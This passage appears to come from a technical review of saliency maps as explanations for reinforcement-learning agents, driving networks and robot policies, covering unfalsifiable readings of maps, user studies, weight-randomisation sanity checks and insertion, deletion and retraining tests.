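| Claims with further evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Two papers supply more than half of the claims. Seventeen come from a 2018 paper by Zhao Yang and colleagues on Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and eight from one by Greydanus and colleagues, so the totals partly reflect the habits of two research groups. Excluding both papers changes the overall result little, because only 3 of the remaining 21 claims have further evidence.

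The survey describes all the claims as about Atari games, but one comes from a paper on CarRacing, a simple driving game with continuous controls. The researchers noticed that hiding parts of the screen barely changed the output of a network trained with continuous controls. They suggested that the difference between no braking and a brake setting of 0.3 is numerically small but matters a great deal to the car. This is the problem of units and scale from the previous section, and it appears in the only claim about an agent with continuous controls. The researchers did not test their explanation either.

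The three claims with further evidence needed only simple checks. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues studied Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface for air. They generated screens that the agent rated highly for each action. The oxygen meter was nearly empty in the screens for every action, although surfacing was the only sensible action when oxygen was that low. They then watched the agent play several games and confirmed that it mostly died of suffocation.

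Zahavy and colleagues' maps of a Breakout agent highlighted the score, so they thought the agent might struggle on the second screen, which differs from the first only in the displayed score. They suggested testing this by training an agent that cannot see the score, but left that experiment for later.

### Claims that no result could refute

One of the two main criticisms *Exploratory Not Explanatory* makes of this practice is that many claims are unfalsifiable. Its example also comes from Seaquest, where the agent should rescue divers and shoot enemies. Zahavy and colleagues saw a map that highlighted a diver while the agent was firing at it, and described the diver as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at".

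It is hard to think of evidence against the claim that the agent "misunderstood". The same map and the same shot could come from an agent that confuses divers with enemies, one that fires at anything that moves, or one that fires constantly and sometimes hits a diver.

To avoid this, the survey recommends a fixed form for claims: a stated set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a stated representation, which results in a stated behaviour. For example, the claim about the diver could become "divers are salient, so the agent has learned to treat them as enemies, which results in it firing as often at a diver as at an enemy in the same position, and less often at empty water". A tester could then count the agent's shots when the same position holds a diver, an enemy or only water. If the agent fires as often at empty water as at a diver, the claim is false.

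Critics also say that reading the maps is subjective. The maps include no definitions of ideas such as "aiming" or "preparing", so each reader decides which patterns count as which. For example, Zhao Yang and colleagues wrote that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when the highlighted region moves from the other cars to the mileage counter shortly before the end of a race.

Objects that a map leaves dark are perhaps a clearer case. When a map of a Freeway agent left out a line of distant cars, Bogdanovic and colleagues concluded that the agent was right to ignore them. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from a dark ball in Pong that their agent did not need to watch it, but they treated a dark ghost in Ms. Pac-Man as a flaw in the agent. The Pong agent beat its opponent more than 95% of the time, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man agent played worse than people do. All three readings may be correct,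 but the researchers already knew how well each agent played, and a dark region did not distinguish a skilled agent from a poor one.

Researchers have also interpreted similar maps of Breakout in different ways. A good player can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues described an agent that switches into a "tunneling mode". Nikulin and colleagues thought one of their agents valued the finished tunnel as a strategy, while another just aimed wherever it had already broken bricks. These interpretations predict different behaviour if someone moves the tunnel. In the survey paper's experiments, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel when it was moved.

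### The same practice on robots

In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated household robot to pick up objects and drew Grad-CAM maps of its policy, which outputs three numbers for moving the gripper and one for grasping. The researchers computed a map for each number at the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, then averaged the three movement maps. In three scenes, the maps for both the head and arm cameras highlighted the joints of the robot's arm. The researchers took this to suggest that the robot had learned to track its arm.

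They also printed a warning next to the maps that cites the survey of Atari claims and calls the analysis a "speculative starting point for further investigation". This presentation is much more careful than those in most of the Atari papers, although the heading above the maps still contains the phrase "emergence of self-tracking".

Another experiment in the same paper comes close to testing the idea. Szot and colleagues trained policies with an invisible arm, which could touch and move objects but did not appear in the camera images. They report success rates of roughly 80–90% across the camera set-ups they tried, so a robot can evidently learn the task without seeing its arm. This doesn't settle what the mapped policy does, because the invisible-arm policies learned that way from the start and all the policies also receive the arm's joint positions as numbers. A direct test would make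 the arm invisible only after training the policy that produced the maps, then check whether that policy still picks up objects. The simulator can already render the scene without the arm.

Using Grad-CAM raises a smaller doubt because, as with steering angles, it leaves out regions that push the gripper in the negative direction. Averaging the three movement maps does not restore those regions.

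More recent papers on robot arms tend to use attention weights. The three below are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common the practice is.

| Work | Map | Reading | Change to a highlighted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szot and colleagues | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | The robot tracks its own arm | None for the mapped policy |
| Dai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AimBot* | Attention in layer 1, head 11 | Training with drawn guides improves focus on relevant objects | None in the map analysis |
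| Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide* | Attention, with no layer or head named | Decisions rest on the regions where robot and object meet | None in the map analysis |
| Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *LiLa-WAM* | Attention in all 12 layers for one task, with no head named | Two parts of the input divide the work between them | None in the map analysis |

AimBot draws a line on the camera image to show where the gripper is pointing and adds a crosshair to the view from the wrist. Dai and colleagues compared a VLA trained on these images with one trained on ordinary images. They showed the attention of a single head (one of the parallel sets of weights in a layer), which was more concentrated on the relevant objects in the model trained with AimBot. The VLA's Llama 2 language model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they could have shown any of 1,024 heads, and a different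 one might look less convincing.

It is also unclear what the concentrated attention responds to. If the image contained the drawn line, attention to the line would look much like attention to the object at its end. Without the line, the model trained with AimBot was processing a kind of image it had not seen during fine-tuning.

The same paper has much better evidence that the guides help. Across three VLAs and 150 trials on a real robot, failures fell from 60 to 24, and those caused by a misplaced grasp fell from 22 to 7. In simulation, one of the VLAs succeeded on 91.0% of long tasks with correct guides, 85.2% with none, and 77.4% when Dai and colleagues trained and tested it with randomly misplaced guides. These results show, without relying on the attention picture, that the content of the guides affects behaviour.

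WorldGuide trains a policy using a second network that predicts the results of actions, including failed ones. Liu and colleagues coloured only the top 3–10% of the attention and found it on grippers, handles and other objects relevant to the task. They concluded that the background receives minimal attention and that the model is strongly immune to visual distractors.

That conclusion is hard to support from the pictures because the cut-off, taken literally, leaves at least 90% of the attention uncoloured. Suppose five patches on a mug each receive 2% of the attention, and the other 200 patches in the image each receive 0.45%. The picture would show a bright mug on an uncoloured background, although the background received 90% of the attention.

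The paper also reports success rates, which are a better guide to whether distractors matter. On 12 simulated two-arm tasks, the policy with WorldGuide succeeded 85.7% of the time in clean scenes and 86.1% with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds. Without WorldGuide, it succeeded 80.1% and 80.2% of the time, so it was about as insensitive to these changes. WorldGuide improved success in both settings, but these numbers are not evidence that it did so by making the policy ignore the background.

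LiLa-WAM has no language input. It represents each task with a task token, which is a vector computed from the first and last frames of demonstrations. It generates movements from a separate set of action tokens. Yang and colleagues showed attention maps for every layer instead of one, which left less room to choose a flattering picture. They saw the task token attend to the objects involved and the action tokens attend to whatever guides the movement.

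In one of the paper's two figures, however, the action tokens attend mostly to the arm and gripper, while in the other, which shows a robot placing a small fan on a pad, they attend mostly to the fan. Both patterns can be true, since the gripper is next to the fan when grasping it, but the paper interprets both as the same division of labour. It's not obvious what pattern would have counted against that interpretation. In addition, the action tokens attend to 64 compressed tokens that can each draw on the whole image, so showing this attention on the image requires a further step that may introduce errors.

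One experiment in the paper suggests that low attention may not mean low importance. Attention from the visual tokens to the action tokens stayed low throughout, yet suppressing it reduced average success on ten simulated tasks from 70.0% to 64.8%. With 50 attempts per task, that is a drop from 350 successes to 324, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. The experiment tested links inside the network and did not directly test the regions highlighted in the images.

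### Do the maps help people?

Researchers who publish a map have usually studied the agent for months. User studies test whether other people can answer questions about the agent better with a map than without one. How much the map helps seems to depend heavily on the question.

Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students at Oregon State University to spot an overfitted Breakout agent. The researchers had trained this agent on frames with extra pixels encoding an expert's move. A control agent had seen random values in those pixels and had to learn from the game itself. Both agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart from their play. The students watched videos of the two agents without maps, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with maps.

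| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfitted agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the overfitted agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball when they had no maps, and 67.7% named the extra pixels when they had them. Many students wrote that they had changed their minds after seeing the agent look at "the green dots".

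This is a real benefit, since nobody noticed the flaw from the behaviour alone. However, the study is small, and every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may come from watching the videos twice. The flaw was also very easy to see on a map, because it appeared as a compact group of pixels outside the playing area and students could compare the agent with one that lacked the flaw. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the right agent.

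A later study used a harder task and got much worse results. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving, while the fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive. The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, saw a game position with an explanation of the agent's decision and had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, in random order.

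| Explanation | Form | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did in a similar situation during training | Video | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | Text and chart | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action | Text | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | Image | 22.5% |

Participants who saw SARFA maps scored almost exactly as expected from guessing. Someone who guesses all four answers has a 32% chance of getting every one wrong and a 5% chance of getting at least three right. With the maps, 33 of the 100 participants got every answer wrong, and 5 got at least three right. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, participants most often mistook the agent whose goal was to lose a life for one whose goal was to eat dots.

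Towers and colleagues attribute these errors to a difference between how people and networks use what is on the screen. A participant who sees a highlighted dot assumes the agent wants to eat it, but the network may use the dot for something else. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the maps were faithful to the network, so its results can't distinguish a poor map from one that participants misread.

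The question was arguably unfair to SARFA, which explains the next action, whereas a goal unfolds over a whole game. The plain description of the next action did only slightly better than the maps. Even the chart of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was losing lives, the only one with negative expected rewards. But researchers often infer goals and strategies from maps, such as when they conclude that an agent is aiming at a target or preparing for the next race. They are then answering much the same kind of question as these participants, although they watch maps over whole episodes and each participant saw a single image.

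Participants were also generally overconfident about how well they had understood, and their ratings of how easy each explanation was to use and understand did not correlate with their accuracy. Users could therefore tell a developer that a map is helpful when they have learned nothing from it.

Both studies used Atari games, where a viewer sees the whole screen and can learn the rules in a minute. A safety driver or robot operator must follow several camera views and may have only seconds to react, so the percentages should not be applied to them. The design of the Oregon study would transfer more easily. Engineers could compare two driving networks, one of which relies on a marker planted in its training images. Half the engineers would see maps and half would see only the video. Using separate groups would also avoid making participants watch everything twice.

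### Agreement with human gaze

Another way to judge a map is to record where people look while they play the same game and measure how closely the map matches their gaze. This is more objective than asking readers whether a map looks sensible, because it gives a score instead of relying on their impressions. It still measures only plausibility, because eye-tracking data contain no information about the network.

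Ranking methods by how well their maps agree with human gaze can favour a map that hides an agent's flaw. The overfitted Breakout agent, for example, relies on extra pixels that a person has no reason to look at. A map that wrongly highlighted the ball and paddle would therefore agree with gaze better than a faithful map.

High agreement can have other causes too. People look at small moving objects, and a method that responds only to edges or contrast would highlight many of the same things even if the network ignored them. Gaze is also an imperfect record of the information a player uses, because players notice things at the edge of their vision and can remember where an object was.

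Comparing maps with human gaze can still show how people and agents differ. If a separate test has shown that a map is faithful, low agreement with gaze means that the agent solves the task differently from a person. Without such a test, low agreement could equally mean that the map is wrong.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends keeping the maps as a tool for exploration. Some of the best results with game agents came from using them this way.

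Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, used saliency maps to find two programming errors in their agent. The agent had separate value and advantage streams, like the network that Wang and colleagues used for Enduro. It was already scoring more than 3,000 points, and nothing in the score suggested a fault. They drew maps for each stream with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic, and only the advantage stream seemed to be learning. They checked the value stream's code and found one layer connected wrongly and another mistake where the two streams merged.

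Maps also helped the researchers with a different agent that was failing to learn. No gradient was reaching the input from the output. They checked the network layer by layer and traced the problem to its bidirectional layers. The agent began to learn when they replaced those layers. The map was less essential in this case because the printed gradients were also zero.

Researchers disagree about whether guided backpropagation reflects what a network has learned (discussed in the next section). This dispute matters little for the two programming errors, because the maps led Rosynski and colleagues to lines of code that were faulty whether or not the maps were reliable.

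Greydanus and colleagues used maps in a similar way on their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents. The maps highlighted corridors but neither the ghosts nor Ms. Pac-Man herself. The agents seemed to work out their position from the corridors, which look different once the dots are gone. This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can confirm this from the training set-up without a map. The researchers also suggested that the missing penalty explains why the agents failed to avoid ghosts, but this is still a hypothesis. They could have tested it by adding a penalty and training again.

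On a robot, maps could save even more work, because physical trials are slow. Dai and colleagues ran 50 trials on a real arm for each policy they compared. At that rate, covering each of 256 image patches would take 12,800 trials, while covering the five brightest would take 250. The saving depends on the map being roughly right, and a tester who covers only bright patches will miss any important patch that the map left dark. Some trials should therefore cover randomly chosen dark patches.

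## Tests that randomise the trained network

Using a map to decide which image regions to test saves work only if the map depends on what the network has learned. A randomisation test checks this by replacing the learned weights with random ones and redrawing the map. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

### How the test works

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers. They drew a map for the trained network, gave the output layer random weights, and drew the map again for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact.

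They compared each new map with the original using three measures. Spearman rank correlation checks whether the pixels keep the same order of importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average level, variation and pattern within small windows. The third measure correlates the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map.

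Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

The outcome can depend on the measure. On a large photo classifier, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM passes. Integrated Gradients kept a high rank correlation when they ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline. With the usual black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so on a game with a black background the map would outline the ball and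 paddle even for an untrained agent.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test in which they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

Failure suggests that a method is unsuitable for finding faults in a network, but a pass shows only that its map depends on the weights in some way. Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

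### Four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the test on agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that alter the image: occlusion, Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA. To calibrate the similarity measures, they compared 100 pairs of random maps and got average similarities below 0.04. They also compared each map with an inverted copy, so that a method could not pass only because its signs had flipped.

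Occlusion, RISE and SARFA clearly depended on the learned weights. The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer converts the network's internal features into a choice of action. Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find out why. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

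A short calculation suggests why. Let h be the values in the last hidden layer and h′ the values after the blur. The output layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W, so the outputs change by W(h − h′). If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², and there are m actions, the average blur score is

½ E‖W(h − h′)‖² = ½ m s² ‖h − h′‖²

The score is then proportional to how much the hidden layer changed. A random output layer therefore still gives a map of the regions that affect the hidden layer, and that map can look much like the original. For a single action, the change is as likely to be positive as negative, so a random layer scrambles the signs across the map.

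This matters for robots because Zhang and colleagues' score for VLAs also adds up squared changes over all outputs. With 128 outputs, random weights would average out even more completely than with an Atari agent's few actions. The calculation is only approximate for their flow-matching policy, but it suggests their maps might also depend little on the final layer. Since a robot has no single chosen action to score, researchers could instead draw a signed map for each output, such as "gripper moves left", and test each map separately.

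LIME passed on rank correlation and SSIM but had a very high HOG correlation. Huber and colleagues think this probably comes from LIME's patches, which are the same whether the network is trained or random. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score, so the borders between patches appear as edges in both saliency maps, even if the scores have changed completely.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them, as many driving systems must do with cars and pedestrians. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors trained on everyday photographs. They made saliency maps for each box's label and position, using guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and a version of each that averages maps over noisy copies of the image.

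They judged the maps from 15 images by eye on six criteria, such as whether the fully randomised detector's map still looked like an edge detector's output. Each criterion added or subtracted one point, and a method got an extra point if it met at least one of them. The averaged versions scored the same as the originals:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
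| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The paper is inconsistent about what these scores mean. Its results section says all the methods pass, its conclusion says only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass, and its captions say Faster R-CNN fails. Faster R-CNN's randomised maps had a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM for guided backpropagation.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the easiest detector to explain. But they also mention a simpler reason why guided backpropagation did better on EfficientDet-D0. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. On that detector it is effectively the plain gradient, which had already passed on classifiers. Switching detectors may therefore change what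 guided backpropagation computes.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's outcome depends on the task and the data. In an image of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. An untrained network already responds to shapes and edges, so its map may also show the digit and look like the trained network's map, even if the saliency method works perfectly.

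They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group of classes while ignoring the other object. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both halves for a random network. The evidence is mainly example maps rather than similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the network's weights.

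If their criticism is right, it mostly weakens the evidence that a failed test provides against a method. A Breakout screen contains little besides bricks, a ball and a paddle, so a good method might highlight the same things for a trained and an untrained agent. Three methods passed on Atari despite this difficulty.

Passes have a different weakness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score. For two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

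(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well. In Binder and colleagues' own experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on randomisation but better at predicting the effect of hiding parts of the image.

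The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods. It is more useful for finding a specific fault, as Huber and colleagues did when they changed one part of the blur method at a time.

### A steering network

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) appear to have published the only randomisation test on a driving network, in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They studied a network that predicts a steering angle from a single image, and two that mark the drivable road and the lane lines. To make each map, they searched for a small change to the image that shifts the output by about 0.1, then scored each pixel by how much it changed.

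When the steering network was randomised from the output layer inwards, the rank correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44 partway through, then rose to 0.56 by the time the whole network was random. The maps for the road and lane networks became almost constant, so there was no order of pixels to compare and the rank correlation is undefined. Those maps lost their original structure, but the test does not measure how gradually.

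Safaei and colleagues conclude that the steering map depends substantially on the trained weights, and attribute the remaining similarity to the geometry of the image. This is a fair reading, although 0.56 is high agreement with a network that has learned nothing. The search also adds some variation. When the researchers repeated the search from slightly different starting points on six frames, maps of the same trained steering network had an average rank correlation of 0.82. Randomisation therefore probably reduces the correlation by less than the drop from 1.00 suggests.

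They also ran a more informative check, which compares two trained copies of the steering network. They added a small patch to a corner of each image. For one copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle, and the network learned to read the patch and almost ignore the road. For the other, the brightness was meaningless, so the network had to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's steering.

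The patch covered 4.9% of the frame. In the copy that relied on the patch, it received about 17% of the map's total score, or 3.5 times its share of the frame, compared with 0.7 times in the copy that used the road. The method can therefore distinguish two networks that steer similarly for different reasons. But even in the copy where the patch almost entirely determined the steering, most of the score fell outside it. The patch was also well away from the road, and a cue on the road surface might be harder to separate. A similar check did not work for the road and lane networks.

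All of these tests used recorded images, and none of the three networks was driving a car.

### Robots with pretrained encoders

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomisation test of attribution maps for a VLA or another robot-arm policy, and probably nobody has for navigation agents either. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) measured the plausibility of maps for four navigation models by comparing them with regions that people had marked as important at 200 decision points. With Zhang and colleagues' method, between 48% and 66% of the highest-scoring 1% of pixels fell inside the marked regions. Drawing the same maps for untrained copies of the models would show how much of this agreement comes from training and how much from doorways and stairs being prominent in the images.

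Pretrained visual encoders make the test harder to run on a robot than on an Atari agent. *JEPA Dots* (2026) describes two policies with frozen encoders, which robot training leaves unchanged. In the smaller policy, the encoder holds 86.8 million of the 92.4 million vision and policy parameters. In the larger, it holds 304.7 million of 310.4 million. Randomising all the parameters trained on the robot's task would therefore change only 6% of these parameters in the smaller policy and 2% in the larger.

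The map may then stay similar even if the method is faithful, as Binder and colleagues' argument shows. If the encoder does not respond to part of the image, no later layer can, whether that layer's weights are trained or random. A faithful map must therefore leave that part dark in both cases.

For example, suppose that hiding a mug changes the encoder's output by 5 units, hiding the table edge changes it by 4, and hiding the wall changes it by 0.1. With random action layers, the squared-change scores would, on average, be in the ratio 25 to 16 to 0.01. Trained layers that respond only weakly to the table edge might give 25, 1 and 0.01. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though training has cut the table edge's score from 64% of the mug's to 4%.

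This effect can be large in image classifiers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of a classifier and tested SplitLRP, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network. The maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of about 0.99. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, add to the problem. Binder and colleagues found that a classifier with skip connections gave similar outputs after they randomised a single layer, so its maps should be similar too. The transformers inside VLAs also have skip connections.

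Randomising the encoder as well would probably change the map a great deal. That would show that the map depends on the encoder, which may have learned mostly from photographs, but it would show little about what the policy learned from robot demonstrations.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with pairs of photographs suggests a better comparison. Besides the random network, they drew maps for a pretrained network that had not yet learned the new task. Its maps highlighted both objects, while the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the relevant one. If robot training changes a VLA's encoder, a tester could restore the encoder's original weights and see which parts of the map disappear.

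A frozen encoder leaves nothing to restore, so the data version of the test is more suitable. A tester could pair each camera image with an action from a different demonstration, train new action layers on these mismatched pairs, and compare the maps. For the two *JEPA Dots* policies, this would require retraining fewer than 6 million parameters.

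## Tests that hide or reveal parts of the image

A map can depend on the trained weights and still rank the wrong regions highest, so researchers use insertion and deletion tests to check the ranking. A deletion test hides the regions of an image one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the same order. If the ranking is right, the output drops quickly during deletion and recovers quickly during insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed this pair of tests for image classifiers, and other researchers have since adapted them to game agents and robots.

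### The area under the curve

For example, suppose a Pong screen consists of four equal regions: the ball, the paddle, the score display and empty background. The agent moves up with probability 0.9 when it sees both the ball and the paddle, 0.5 when it sees only the ball, 0.3 when it sees only the paddle, and 0.1 when it sees neither. The score display and the background do not affect this probability. Map A ranks the ball first, then the paddle, the score display and the background. Map B ranks them in reverse.

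| Regions hidden or revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The area under the curve summarises each row as one number. Every step covers a quarter of the screen, so the area under map A's deletion curve is ¼ × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25, where each number in brackets is the average of two neighbouring outputs. A smaller area is better in a deletion test and a larger one is better in an insertion test, so map A does better on both.

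When both tests use the same fill-in, inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order, so the same two areas appear in both tests. But the fill-ins often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour but started insertion from a blurred image. They warned that a classifier might mistake an oval patch revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon, and blur makes such sharp outlines less of a problem. They avoided blur for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still uses blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. A method that does well on one test and badly on the other may just suit one of the fill-ins.

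Redundancy can also make the two tests give different results. The car described earlier needs only one of two lane lines, and a wall and the sky fill the rest of the image. One map ranks both lines first, while another ranks one line first and the other last. Revealing a single line restores normal steering, so both maps get an insertion score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is normal steering throughout. In the deletion test, the map with both lines first scores 0.38 and the other scores 0.88, because the car stays on course until the last line disappears. Only the deletion test shows that the second map ranks one of the lines too low.

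That example assumes a scale for normal steering, which the tester has to invent. Unlike a higher class probability, a larger steering angle doesn't mean more confidence, only a sharper turn. For a car or robot, the tester could score how close the output stays to the original when the image is altered, how accurate the new output is, or whether the agent still completes its task.

### Retraining on the altered images

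In a deletion test, the output may fall because the image has lost evidence or because the altered image looks unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not learned to handle such images.

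Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), accounts for this. The tester makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and records its accuracy. Better maps should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

On three photo datasets, gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings and usually worse. All three appeared to work when the researchers skipped the retraining. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better than random. One averages the squared scores and the other takes their variance.

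ROAR's main weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the network that the maps explain. In one of their examples, they fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal. Removing the other 12 features first quickly reduced the original model's accuracy, while retrained models lost nothing until the four informative features started to go. The researchers count this in favour of retraining, since this ranking is the worst possible one. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore relied on those 12, and a faithful map should have given them some importance. Someone investigating a crash needs to know what a particular trained network uses, and ROAR is better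 at finding where the information is.

Filling in hidden pixels more realistically may make retraining unnecessary. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (remove and debias), which estimates the hidden pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. With this fill-in, the rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and at 0.94 when the least important were removed first. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in both ROAR and ROAD, linked to how blurry a map is. A smooth Grad-CAM map and a grainy gradient map could therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

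Retraining results are harder to interpret for an agent than for a classifier. A policy that learns by trial and error on altered frames also plays differently, so it meets different situations. Its score may drop because of the altered frames or because of the different situations. A later section covers retraining results for learned masks.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran an insertion test on the same agents and methods as in their randomisation test. They left out the deletion test because they considered it too similar to the way these methods make their maps. For each of 1,000 states per game, they started with a fully hidden frame and revealed 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time. They ran the test once with the hidden pixels filled in black, which is close to the background colour of most Atari games, and once with random colours.

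Huber and colleagues also scored two outputs, because a Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action. In the earlier example, hiding the score display lowered the Q-value of "left" from 2 to 1, but its advantage over the average of the three actions stayed at 1.33. They tested maps on state value using the chosen action's Q-value divided by its Q-value on the complete frame, and on the choice of action using the advantage.

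The table shows the best method in each test, with the score of randomly generated maps in brackets. LIME had three versions, which split the image into patches differently, and the table shows the best of them.

| Game | State value, black | Advantage, black | State value, random colours | Advantage, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
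| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur method 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

RISE came first in five of the 16 tests, LIME in four, SARFA in three and occlusion in two. Random maps beat every method in the other two. In every game except Breakout, SARFA did best on advantage when the fill-in was black. This fits its design, which ignores changes that all actions share. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for explaining the value of the state.

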